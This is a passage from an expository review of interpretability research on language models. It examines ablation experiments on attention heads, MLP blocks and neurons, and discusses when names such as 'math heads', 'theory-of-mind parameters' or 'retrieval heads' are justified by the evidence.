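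To find the heads, Bair and colleagues removed many random subsets of heads and recorded the accuracy each time. They then fitted a regression on the assumption that only a few heads matter and that their effects are additive. This took as few as 100 evaluations of the model, whereas removing the heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024. However, the method treats interactions between heads as noise, so it can miss two heads when each can compensate for the loss of the other.

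The search ranks heads only by how much their removal harms the target task, regardless of the effect on other tasks, so it is a real finding that removing most of the selected heads affects other tasks so little. But the search sometimes selected heads whose removal harms many abilities at once. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and filtered them out before measuring specificity. In the Llama models, most universal heads are among the last few heads of the first two layers.

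Removing a single universal head of Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29, lowered the maths score by 81.3 points, the coding score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. On school maths problems, the damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one set of coding problems, it always wrote the same function, which tests whether a number is prime. If necessity were the only criterion, L1H29 would deserve the name "math head" more than the five math heads do, since removing all five lowered scores on the same two maths tests by about 50 points. But L1H29 is not specific to maths, and the strange outputs suggest that the model needs it to answer almost any question coherently.

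Filtering out such heads is a reasonable way to find specialised ones, but the table then can't show how much of a model's mathematical ability depends on specialised heads. In preliminary experiments, a model that kept the heads specific to a task and lost most of the others did poorly even on that task.

### Large units and small ones

Li and Subramani filtered nothing out and included MLP blocks as well as heads. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a multiple-choice science exam.

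For every task, they took 1,000 pairs of prompts with different answers and estimated how much each component contributed to the difference. They kept the top 10 per cent of components for each pair, and defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the pairs. They then set the outputs of the circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons.

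They also used two methods of estimation, both refinements of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation. *Reuse* in the table is the share of the units selected for a typical pair of prompts that also belong to the task's circuit:

| Units | Method | Specificity gap (points) | Reuse (per cent) |
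|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5 |

When the units are heads and blocks, each task uses much the same components from one prompt to the next. These circuits mostly pass the test of necessity, since removing one usually does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. But they aren't specific to their tasks, because removing another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as removing its own.

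Neurons show the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by nearly 30 points more than removing another task's neurons, except in the indirect-object task, where the removal had no effect. But about 96 per cent of the neurons that matter for a typical prompt don't belong to the task's circuit. A name such as "addition neurons" would accurately describe the few neurons that recur across prompts but leave out most of those the model uses for any given sum.

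Part of the explanation is the size of the units that researchers remove. An MLP block in these models contains between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons, and some of them will probably respond to any difference between two prompts. The search will therefore tend to select the same blocks for every task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a circuit with about a tenth of the components would contain most of the model's MLP blocks. Removing that circuit would probably destroy every ability the model has.

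This also helps reconcile the result with the finding on the math heads. Bair and colleagues removed 5 of 1,024 heads, less than half a per cent, and left every MLP block intact. Li and Subramani removed roughly a tenth of all components, including the blocks that every task depends on. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, as does one of the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

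Shared components do not fully explain why removing one task's circuit harms other tasks. Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, using a stricter definition of a circuit as the components selected for every prompt. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. Both groups of researchers therefore found relatively specific components for arithmetic, using different methods and models.

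The components in a circuit also depend on the method used to select them. Li and Subramani compared circuits by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Researchers who name a set of components after a task should at least check that another method finds most of the same set.

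### Specific to a domain

The strongest evidence for specialised neurons comes from larger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). They sorted the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists say engage different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning.

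Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used attribution patching to find the neurons that contributed most to the difference, and kept the top 0.1 per cent, or between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons per model. Then they disrupted the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. When the two tasks belonged to the same domain, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average, and when they belonged to different domains, it fell by 2.5. The results for each domain's neurons were:

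| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, the domain closest to the supposed theory-of-mind parameters. A difference as large as the one between 7.9 and 2.0 would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it is not significant by the usual standard. The social tasks may also have little in common. One is about how a person who has won a competition feels, another about whether someone is a person's boss, and another about whether it is acceptable to open a sibling's package.

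The average of 25.9 points overstates the loss in the less clear domains, because formal reasoning supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points, still far above the loss across domains.

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the neurons might reflect the vocabulary rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can handle the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. The top neurons for the language tasks were still distinct from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning no longer formed clearly separate groups. If vocabulary alone produced the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 small too. They also found that similarity between the prompts explains some, but not all, of the overlap in neurons within a domain.

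One informal example shows a double dissociation. Han and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons removed, the model reached the right conclusions but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. With its physical-reasoning neurons removed, it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong. They removed the top 5 per cent of neurons here, instead of 0.1 per cent, to make the effect visible in a single answer.

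Whether specificity appears to fall as more neurons are disrupted depends on the statistic used. In the same model, disrupting the top 0.05 per cent of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Disrupting the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The ratio between the two losses fell from about 13 to 2.6, so specificity seems to have declined. But the difference between them rose from 13.8 to 26.4 points, which a researcher could report as an increase. The ratio is less misleading here because a loss of 16.6 points is serious damage to unrelated abilities.

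### What replaces the removed activation

Han and colleagues did not silence the neurons in their main experiment. While the model solved 86 + 15, they gave the chosen neurons the values they would have had on 86 + 16. This does more than remove information, because it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In the terms of Li and Janson, it adds spoofing to deletion. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B with mean and zero ablation. In each cell, the number before the slash is the loss within the domain and the number after it is the loss outside:

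| Domain | Value from the altered problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The loss is still larger within the domain in every cell, but the effect is much smaller. Removing these neurons lowers the model's formal reasoning score by 6 to 8 points rather than 33, and its social reasoning score by less than 2. The model evidently has other ways to solve most of the problems. These neurons are specific to their domains, but the models depend on them much less than the figure of 25.9 points suggests.

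The experiment is also limited because part of the specificity comes from how Han and colleagues chose the neurons. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between two versions of the same problem. A neuron that helps the model read numbers or follow instructions may activate identically on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and would then score zero however much the model depends on it. The selected sets therefore tend to exclude general-purpose neurons. Li and Subramani chose neurons by a similar contrast, so the same caution applies to their gaps of nearly 30 points. Such contrasts don't exclude whole MLP blocks that do general work, because those blocks also contain some neurons that respond to the contrast.

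For heads and MLP blocks, using mean ablation instead of zero ablation made little difference. Li and Subramani found that the gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 for RelP. Setting activations to zero therefore does not explain the contrast between large and small units.

### Near and distant tasks

Whether a name passes a test of specificity depends on which other tasks are tested. L0H27, the only universal head that Bair and colleagues list for Qwen 2.5 14B, is an example. Removing it lowered the model's coding score by 44.5 points, its maths score by 19.7 and its general score by 1.9, and had almost no effect on swearing and rhyming. The name "code head" would pass if the other tasks were only common sense, reading and rhyming, but fails when maths, a neighbouring ability, is included.

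Averaging across tasks can hide a lack of specificity. In Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, the only two tasks with much overlap were the easy and hard halves of the same science exam. Suppose that removing either half's neurons lowers the easy-half score by 30 points, and that removing the other four tasks' neurons doesn't change it. The mean loss from removing other tasks' neurons is then 30/5 = 6 points, which leaves a large specificity gap of 30 − 6 = 24. Yet the neurons would be no more specific to easy questions than to hard ones. Before calling them "easy-science neurons", a researcher should check the loss from removing the most similar task's neurons as well as the mean.

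If removing a part of a model also harms a neighbouring task, the part sometimes needs a broader name. Han and colleagues want to know whether tasks in one domain share neurons, so they treat such harm as evidence of sharing. They never test a set of neurons on the task it came from. Their results support names at the level of a domain, such as "formal-reasoning neurons", but count against narrower ones. If disrupting the neurons for sums also harms logic and code, "addition neurons" is a poor name. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, including sums of two or three numbers in digits and in words, so some of the neighbouring tasks are very similar.

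Tasks can also be closely related because one uses the other's results. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) split questions about images into steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recalling a fact or calculating. They used probes to find heads for each function in six models. In one model, 18 per cent of these heads were linked to more than one function. In a smaller model, they suppressed the heads for recalling facts and tested the model on later steps that it had answered correctly when intact. Accuracy on the mathematical steps fell from 100 to 16.7 per cent.

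This apparently severe failure of specificity may come from earlier errors, because the damaged model's own answers to earlier steps formed part of its input for later ones. If it recalled the wrong formula, even a correct calculation would give the wrong result. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by supplying the correct earlier answers and testing the mathematical step alone. Jiang and colleagues' design suits their aim of studying how the functions depend on one another, but it can't show whether the recall heads take part in calculation.

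Two kinds of head can be impossible to tell apart by what their removal harms. Feucht and colleagues found that removing either function-vector heads or concept induction heads damages translation, so by that measure both could be called "translation heads". They told the two apart by patching head outputs from one translation prompt into another. When they moved the outputs of the concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about something else, Llama 2 7B produced the Chinese word for "child", which shows that these heads had changed the meaning of the output without changing its language.

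Moving the outputs of the function-vector heads instead changed the output language and kept the word's meaning. When the outputs came from a French-to-English prompt, a model translating from German to Russian gave the right word in English. However, the same patch from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt failed to make a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt produce Italian. The successful patches show why translation needs both kinds of head, since one kind supplies the word's meaning and the function-vector heads supply the output language.

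## Capabilities that share a prerequisite

Removing concept induction heads harms synonyms and antonyms as well as translation, probably because a model needs the meaning of a word for all three. An operation that several abilities need is a *shared prerequisite*. A researcher who studies only one of those abilities can easily name the component after it. Call the two abilities A and B, and the operation P:

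1. A needs P, and so does B.
2. Some component performs P.
3. A researcher looks for components whose removal harms A, finds this one and names it after A.
4. Another researcher removes the component and finds that B suffers too.

Both researchers ran their experiments correctly. The component is necessary for A, but the first researcher named it after the ability they were studying rather than after what it does. To find out what it does, an experimenter can measure B, and can also measure P directly with a task that requires little else.

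If some "contract-law heads" only carry details forward from earlier pages, removing them should stop the model from repeating a phone number from page one but hardly affect its answers to legal questions that fit on a single line. If the heads handle law, the model should still be able to repeat the phone number without them.

### Theory-of-mind parameters

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Psychologists test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The reader should know that the bag holds popcorn and that Sam expects chocolate. In another, James leaves his keys in a drawer, and Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is out. The reader has to predict where James will look. Each kind of story has three control versions in which the belief is true,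 for example because the label is correct or because Linda tells James what she did.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights on which such stories depend. They tested 15 models, giving each weight a score:

sensitivity of a weight = average over the stories of (gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)²

The loss here measures how badly the model predicts the final token. These scores form the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*. In a trained model, where the average gradient is close to zero, each score approximates how fast the loss would rise if its weight changed.

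Altering the most sensitive weights damaged the models' general language ability. The researchers therefore made a second list from ordinary web text and removed every weight that appeared on both lists. They set each remaining weight to the average of the unlisted weights in its matrix. They tried 25 list sizes, up to 0.005 per cent of each matrix, and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Choosing the size this way makes the drops look somewhat larger than they would with a size fixed in advance. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001 per cent is 80,000 weights.

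The table shows results for seven of the models before and after the change. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting ordinary text, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Model | All stories | False belief | True belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
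| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 → 50.9 | 57.3 → 53.0 | 61.7 → 50.3 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.9 → 47.9 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 64.7 → 47.8 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

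The average score fell by 11.7 points across 14 models, excluding Jamba, which has a different design. Random changes to the same number of weights had almost no effect. Perplexity barely changed in some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but rose by 19 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model whose stories worsened most.

The control stories are the best evidence on whether the name fits. If the weights served reasoning about other minds, scores should have fallen most on the false-belief stories. Across the 14 models, however, false-belief scores fell by 8.7 points and true-belief scores by 12.7, about a fifth of the starting score in each case. Only two of the Llama models showed a much larger fall on the false-belief stories. Scores fell by 9.8 points even on controls that a reader can answer from the facts alone, because the label is correct or nobody moves the keys. The largest falls, of nearly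 18 points, came in stories where someone tells the main character the truth, which have an extra event to keep track of.

Wu, Guo and colleagues also measured something close to P by asking the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the altered models did worse, especially on the longer passages. The scoring was lenient, since it counted how many of the original tokens appeared in the answer, in any order. Scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, also fell in most models.

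### Rotated vectors and the first token

The altered weights were largest in the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. A head scores an earlier token by the inner product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Most current models put information about distance into this product with *rotary position encoding*, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point about the origin:

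angle = position / b^(2m/d)

Here m is the pair's number, counting from zero, d is the length of the vector, and b is a large constant. Because the query and the key both rotate, the effect of position on their inner product depends only on how far apart the tokens are. With b = 10,000 and d = 128, the first pair turns by 57 degrees per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains that the fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens and the slow ones encode long-range relations.

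Wu, Guo and colleagues propose that the damage spreads as follows:

1. In models with RoPE, the activity in queries and keys concentrates in a few of the pairs, usually slow ones. These are the *dominant frequencies*.
2. The sensitive weights cluster at the same pairs. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, both peak around pairs 39 and 40.
3. Altering these weights turns the key of the first token away from the queries. The average angle between them grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, which by itself lowers the inner product by roughly a tenth.
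4. The first token normally serves as an *attention sink*. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so attention that has no better target goes there. When the inner product falls, some of this attention moves to other tokens.
5. Heads then pass on irrelevant information, and the model understands the text less well. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

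The overlap in step 2 is clear in their plots, but the rest of the chain is less certain. They measured the angles only at positions where the sink had already shifted, and counted any change in attention above 0.01 as a shift. Rotation itself changed the angle to the first token by only 0.11 degrees. The sink therefore seems to depend little on position encoding, and altering the weights may do two kinds of damage, one to the sink and one to the tracking of positions. A mediation experiment could help by restoring attention to the first token in the altered model and checking whether the stories recover.

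Jamba, which combines attention with layers of another type called Mamba and doesn't use RoPE, doesn't show the effect. No list size lowered its score on the stories, and its activations have no dominant frequency. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on RoPE. This is plausible, but Jamba is only one model and differs from the others in several other ways, so its results can't establish that conclusion.

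Jamba also complicates the idea that copying is the prerequisite. Even with its original weights, it copied long passages poorly, yet it did as well on the stories as Llama 3 8B. So either P is something narrower than verbatim copying, or Jamba handles the stories without P.

### Which name the evidence supports

The paper calls these parameters "ToM-sensitive." Strictly, the term means only that the test score is sensitive to these weights, which is true, but readers will probably take it to mean that the weights serve theory of mind. In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release about the August 2025 journal version, Zhang, one of the researchers, describes P when explaining that models form beliefs using "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words."

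The scores for individual MMLU subjects are the best support for the original name. They fell most in subjects such as business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies, and changed little or rose in global facts and high-school mathematics. Wu, Guo and colleagues regard the subjects with the largest drops as closer to theory of mind. They had also excluded the weights that matter most for ordinary text, so the remaining ones should not be general-purpose.

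Neither argument rules out a shared prerequisite. Spotting a logical fallacy has little to do with other minds, whereas recalling a fact requires little from the prompt, so a model that had lost track of the prompt would show much the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the weights may have more to do with short-term memory. The subtraction also removes only weights that are often needed to predict ordinary text. Most words in web text are predictable from the few words before them, so a weight that helps carry a detail across a long passage would hardly affect the average loss and could stay on the list.

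"Context-tracking weights" therefore fits the results better than "theory-of-mind parameters", though it is still a guess about what the weights do. A stricter test would repeat the search with a control that psychologists already use, stories with an outdated photograph instead of a mistaken person. For example, someone photographs keys in a drawer and then moves the keys. If this search found mostly the same weights, there would be little reason to name them after theory of mind.

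### Retrieval heads and step-by-step reasoning

*Retrieval heads* have the better kind of name because the researchers who found them started from the operation, copying tokens from the context. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each head by the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied. A head counted as copying a token if it attended most to that token while the model was producing the same token. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model they tested below 50 per cent on this test, while masking random heads did much less harm.

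When Mistral 7B had to answer at once, masking its retrieval heads made little difference to its performance on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that require several facts. When it reasoned step by step, the same masking made its performance much worse, and it missed details in the question. This is good evidence for a shared prerequisite because the subject matter stays the same and only the need for retrieval changes. Each step of the reasoning refers back to the question or to an earlier step, so the model has to retrieve something each time. A researcher looking for heads that matter in step-by-step mathematics could have found many of the same heads and called them "reasoning heads".

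Later work supports the link but makes the contrast less sharp. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images, by how strongly they attend from a question to the relevant evidence. Masking these heads lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 points for step-by-step ones. Direct answers probably suffered because the model needs information from the picture to answer at all. The paper also notes that step-by-step answers are longer, so masking has more opportunities to disrupt them.

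Researchers tested whether these heads matter because they retrieve information or because of something else they do. They blocked only the heads' attention from the question and answer to the evidence, so the heads could still do everything else. This also did substantial damage, which is much better evidence for naming the heads after retrieval than the damage from masking them entirely.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) applies a similar test to models that count items in a long text by listing them. Ablating the heads that fetch the next item impaired the listing more than ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers. The paper identified the heads on one set of inputs and tested the ablation on another.

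If retrieval is a prerequisite for reasoning, improving it might improve reasoning too. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a training method that uses a copy of the model without its retrieval heads as the example to avoid. The method improved performance on long texts, and most scores for science, mathematics, code and general knowledge stayed level or rose. However, the paper doesn't attribute those gains to the retrieval heads, because the training could have raised the scores for other reasons.

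### Searching one relation at a time

A model given the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" is more likely to answer "Tokyo" than it would be without the first sentence. This tendency to reuse earlier words is called *contextual entrainment*. In 2025, Niu and colleagues found heads whose removal reduces it, and argued that these heads are largely specific to one relation, such as country and capital. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, suspected that the heads looked this specific because the search had covered one relation at a time.

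They used 19 relations, including animals and their categories, objects and their colours, and jobs and workplaces. For each relation they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal best restored the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. Their measure was:

recovery = (rise in the logit difference after removing the heads) / (fall that the distracting sentence caused)

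A recovery of 1 undoes the distraction exactly, and a higher value overcorrects.

| Heads removed (80 in each case) | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| From the mixed search | 1.46 |
| From a search on the same relation | 1.40 |
| From a search on a family of related relations | 1.31 |
| From the family search, excluding the mixed-search heads | 0.96 |
| Heads that the single-relation searches rarely found | 0.08 |
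| Random heads | −0.09 |

The mixed search worked as well as searches tailored to each relation. On average, a single-relation list shared 33 heads with the mixed list, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads in the mixed list, 75 appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation lists, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random lists of 80 heads would include about 63 of them. Results for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

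Heads found by searching on a single relation are still somewhat specific to it. They raised the logit difference by an average of 4.72 on that relation, 3.16 on related ones and 2.80 on unrelated ones. But "capital-city entrainment heads" would be a poor name for a set that has more than half as much effect on relations involving colours or animals.

Removing the heads found by a narrow search also did more damage to other abilities than removing those found by the mixed search. On ordinary factual questions with no distracting sentence, the intact model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent without the mixed-search heads and 72.2 per cent without the country–capital heads. On questions about which constellation a star belongs to, removing the country–capital heads lowered this rate from 85.6 to 41.7 per cent. A search on one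 relation can select heads that help the model recall facts if removing them lowers the distracting answer more than the right one. A search across many relations ranks a head highly only if removing it reduces distraction in most of them.

Removing the mixed-search heads has side effects. On a harder test, where the model had to learn made-up pairings from the prompt, the share of right answers among the top ten tokens fell from 66.9 to 61.0 per cent. Zero ablation also overstates how much of the distraction these heads carry. When Zheng and Shi gave the heads the outputs they would have had without the distracting sentence, recovery was only 0.60.

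### Three neurons that every ability needs

In the extreme case, the prerequisite is whatever lets a model produce sensible text at all. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then masked neurons from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons, mostly in the part of an MLP block that writes back to the residual stream.

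Disabling three neurons in Qwen 2.5 72B was enough to raise its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. The model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, code, mathematics in English and other languages, factual questions and following instructions. The paper's abstract mentions a rise of 20 orders of magnitude in connection with this model, but that figure belongs to Gemma 7B. Anyone who had tested only mathematics could have reported finding three "maths neurons" that were perfectly necessary for it. The universal heads in Llama could be mislabelled in the same way.

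Llama 3.2 1B has four such neurons. Masking all four raised its perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million, while masking any three raised it to 24.9 at most and masking any one to 18.5 at most. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed them. Qin and colleagues take these results as a sign that the neurons work as a group and that the others can partly compensate when one is missing.

The experiment shows that the neurons are a prerequisite for every ability tested, but it provides very little evidence about what they do. When every score is zero, researchers can't tell whether some abilities need the operation more than others. Milder damage, such as masking three of the four neurons, might be more informative, because some tasks could fail before others.

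### Trying to remove one ability and spare the rest

If abilities share prerequisites, removing one cleanly should be easy in some cases and hard in others. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried this for 24 abilities in Llama 3.2 1B. They did not delete any components. They trained a small adjustment to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + c·BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the adjustment can act along only two directions in each matrix, and c is a constant. Training pushed down the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones for the target ability. It also penalised any effect that the adjustment had on general text. The researchers then measured the target ability, perplexity (11.1 in the intact model) and an average score over all 24 abilities. Some of the results:

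| Target ability | Score on the target | Change in the average score (points) | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100 → 0 | +1.9 | 11.1 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | −1.7 | 11.2 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | −11.8 | 12.4 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 → 0 | −8.4 | 13.6 |
| Language generation | 100 → 77.8 | −8.3 | 50.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | −7.1 | 17.2 |
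| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 → 75.0 | +2.1 | 11.0 |
| Classification | 76.9 → 74.4 | −6.3 | 11.3 |
| Creative thinking | 30.0 → 27.5 | −3.1 | 12.0 |
| Language understanding | 100 → 96.7 | −2.0 | 13.6 |

Removing mathematics or moral reasoning did little harm to other abilities. Removing common sense, dialogue, language generation or reading comprehension damaged other abilities too. Fu and colleagues attribute this damage, in the cases of dialogue and generation, to broad circuitry that many tasks share. Spatial reasoning, classification, creative thinking and language understanding were hard to remove. The test sets were small, and the score for each of these four changed by one question. Classification had the worst result of the four, because the attempt to remove it barely affected it but lowered the average by 6.3 points.

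Even the clean removals may not show that the model lost the ability. The target score records how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that had lost the ability should get about half the questions right by guessing. A score of zero in mathematics suggests that training taught the model to avoid right answers, and it may still need to work them out to do so consistently. Fu and colleagues' training objective, as written, would encourage this because it keeps rewarding the model after the two answers are equally likely.

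SCALPEL's successes show that a small change can spoil one set of answers while leaving most others alone. This is weak evidence that an ability has its own machinery, because it could happen even if the model computes all the answers with shared parts. The failures are stronger evidence of sharing, because training penalised side effects on general text and still found no way to remove common sense without damaging other abilities. But the penalty did not directly cover the other 23 abilities, so a method that also trained on those might succeed.

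## One component with several roles

Some components perform a single operation that several abilities depend on. Removing a component can also harm a neighbouring ability because the component does something different there. The line width head that Luger and colleagues studied is an example, since measuring lines and joining up years seem to have no operation in common. A component can also have opposite effects on different tasks, or help one task at another's expense. Even if a component's activations carry separate signals, an experimenter may have no way to remove only one of them.

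### Heads that help with one task and oppose another

Function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidates for this role push against the right answer, although one would expect them to push towards it.

The study used three Pythia models with between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B, and then a fifth pair without a label. For example, 3,5 and 4,5 might be labeled A, and 1,2 and 2,3 labeled B. If the rule is that pairs adding up to more than 7 get an A, the model should label 6,3 as A. One family of rules compares the numbers with each other or with a threshold, and the other checks whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

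Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the choice between A and B was large or depended on the labels in the examples. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. Wang moved one head's direct contribution from one prompt to the other and compared the result with the effect of changing the whole prompt:

role score = (shift from moving the head's contribution) / (shift from changing the whole prompt)

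Heads with an average score of at least 0.05 are *writers*, which support the right label, and heads with −0.05 or less are *cancellers*. Wang then ablated each group on 500 new prompts. The table gives the change in the logit difference (right label minus wrong label) after zero ablation, and the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers:

| Rules | Model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy without cancellers (per cent) |
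|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 → 61.4 |
| Comparison | 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 → 60.0 |
| Comparison | 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 → 65.4 |
| Divisibility | 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| Divisibility | 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 → 58.2 |
| Divisibility | 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 → 59.8 |

In the first row, removing all 14 heads together has no effect on the logit difference, so an experimenter who ablated them as one group would conclude that the model doesn't use them. Self-repair can also hide a component's importance, but here the two groups' effects cancel out. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would also mislead. On the comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects included 9 of the 14 cancellers, counting across the three models, but only 1 of the 27 writers.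 On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The gains in accuracy are less reliable than the changes in the logit difference, because the models are bad at these tasks. If the numbers and rules come up equally often, always giving the more common label would score about 61 per cent on the comparison rules and 71 per cent on the divisibility rules, which is at least as good as any of the intact models. Some of the gain could come from the models giving the common label more often. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's outputs with their average, gives some reason to suspect this. On the divisibility rules, mean-ablating the writers raised accuracy to between 59.6 and 63.4 per cent, although the logit difference fell. Mean-ablating the cancellers again raised the logit difference in all six settings, but accuracy changed by between −0.2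 and +7.4 points.

One canceller, head L11.H4 of the smallest model, shows how a role can depend on the task. On both families of rules, moving its contribution shifts the result by about a fifth of the full amount in the wrong direction. Nearly all of this shift comes from the labels in the examples. When Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the content paired with each weight, the negative contribution fell by 82 per cent on the comparison rules and 52 per cent on the divisibility rules. The head's negative contribution therefore depends on the content it takes from the examples and is more than a constant bias.

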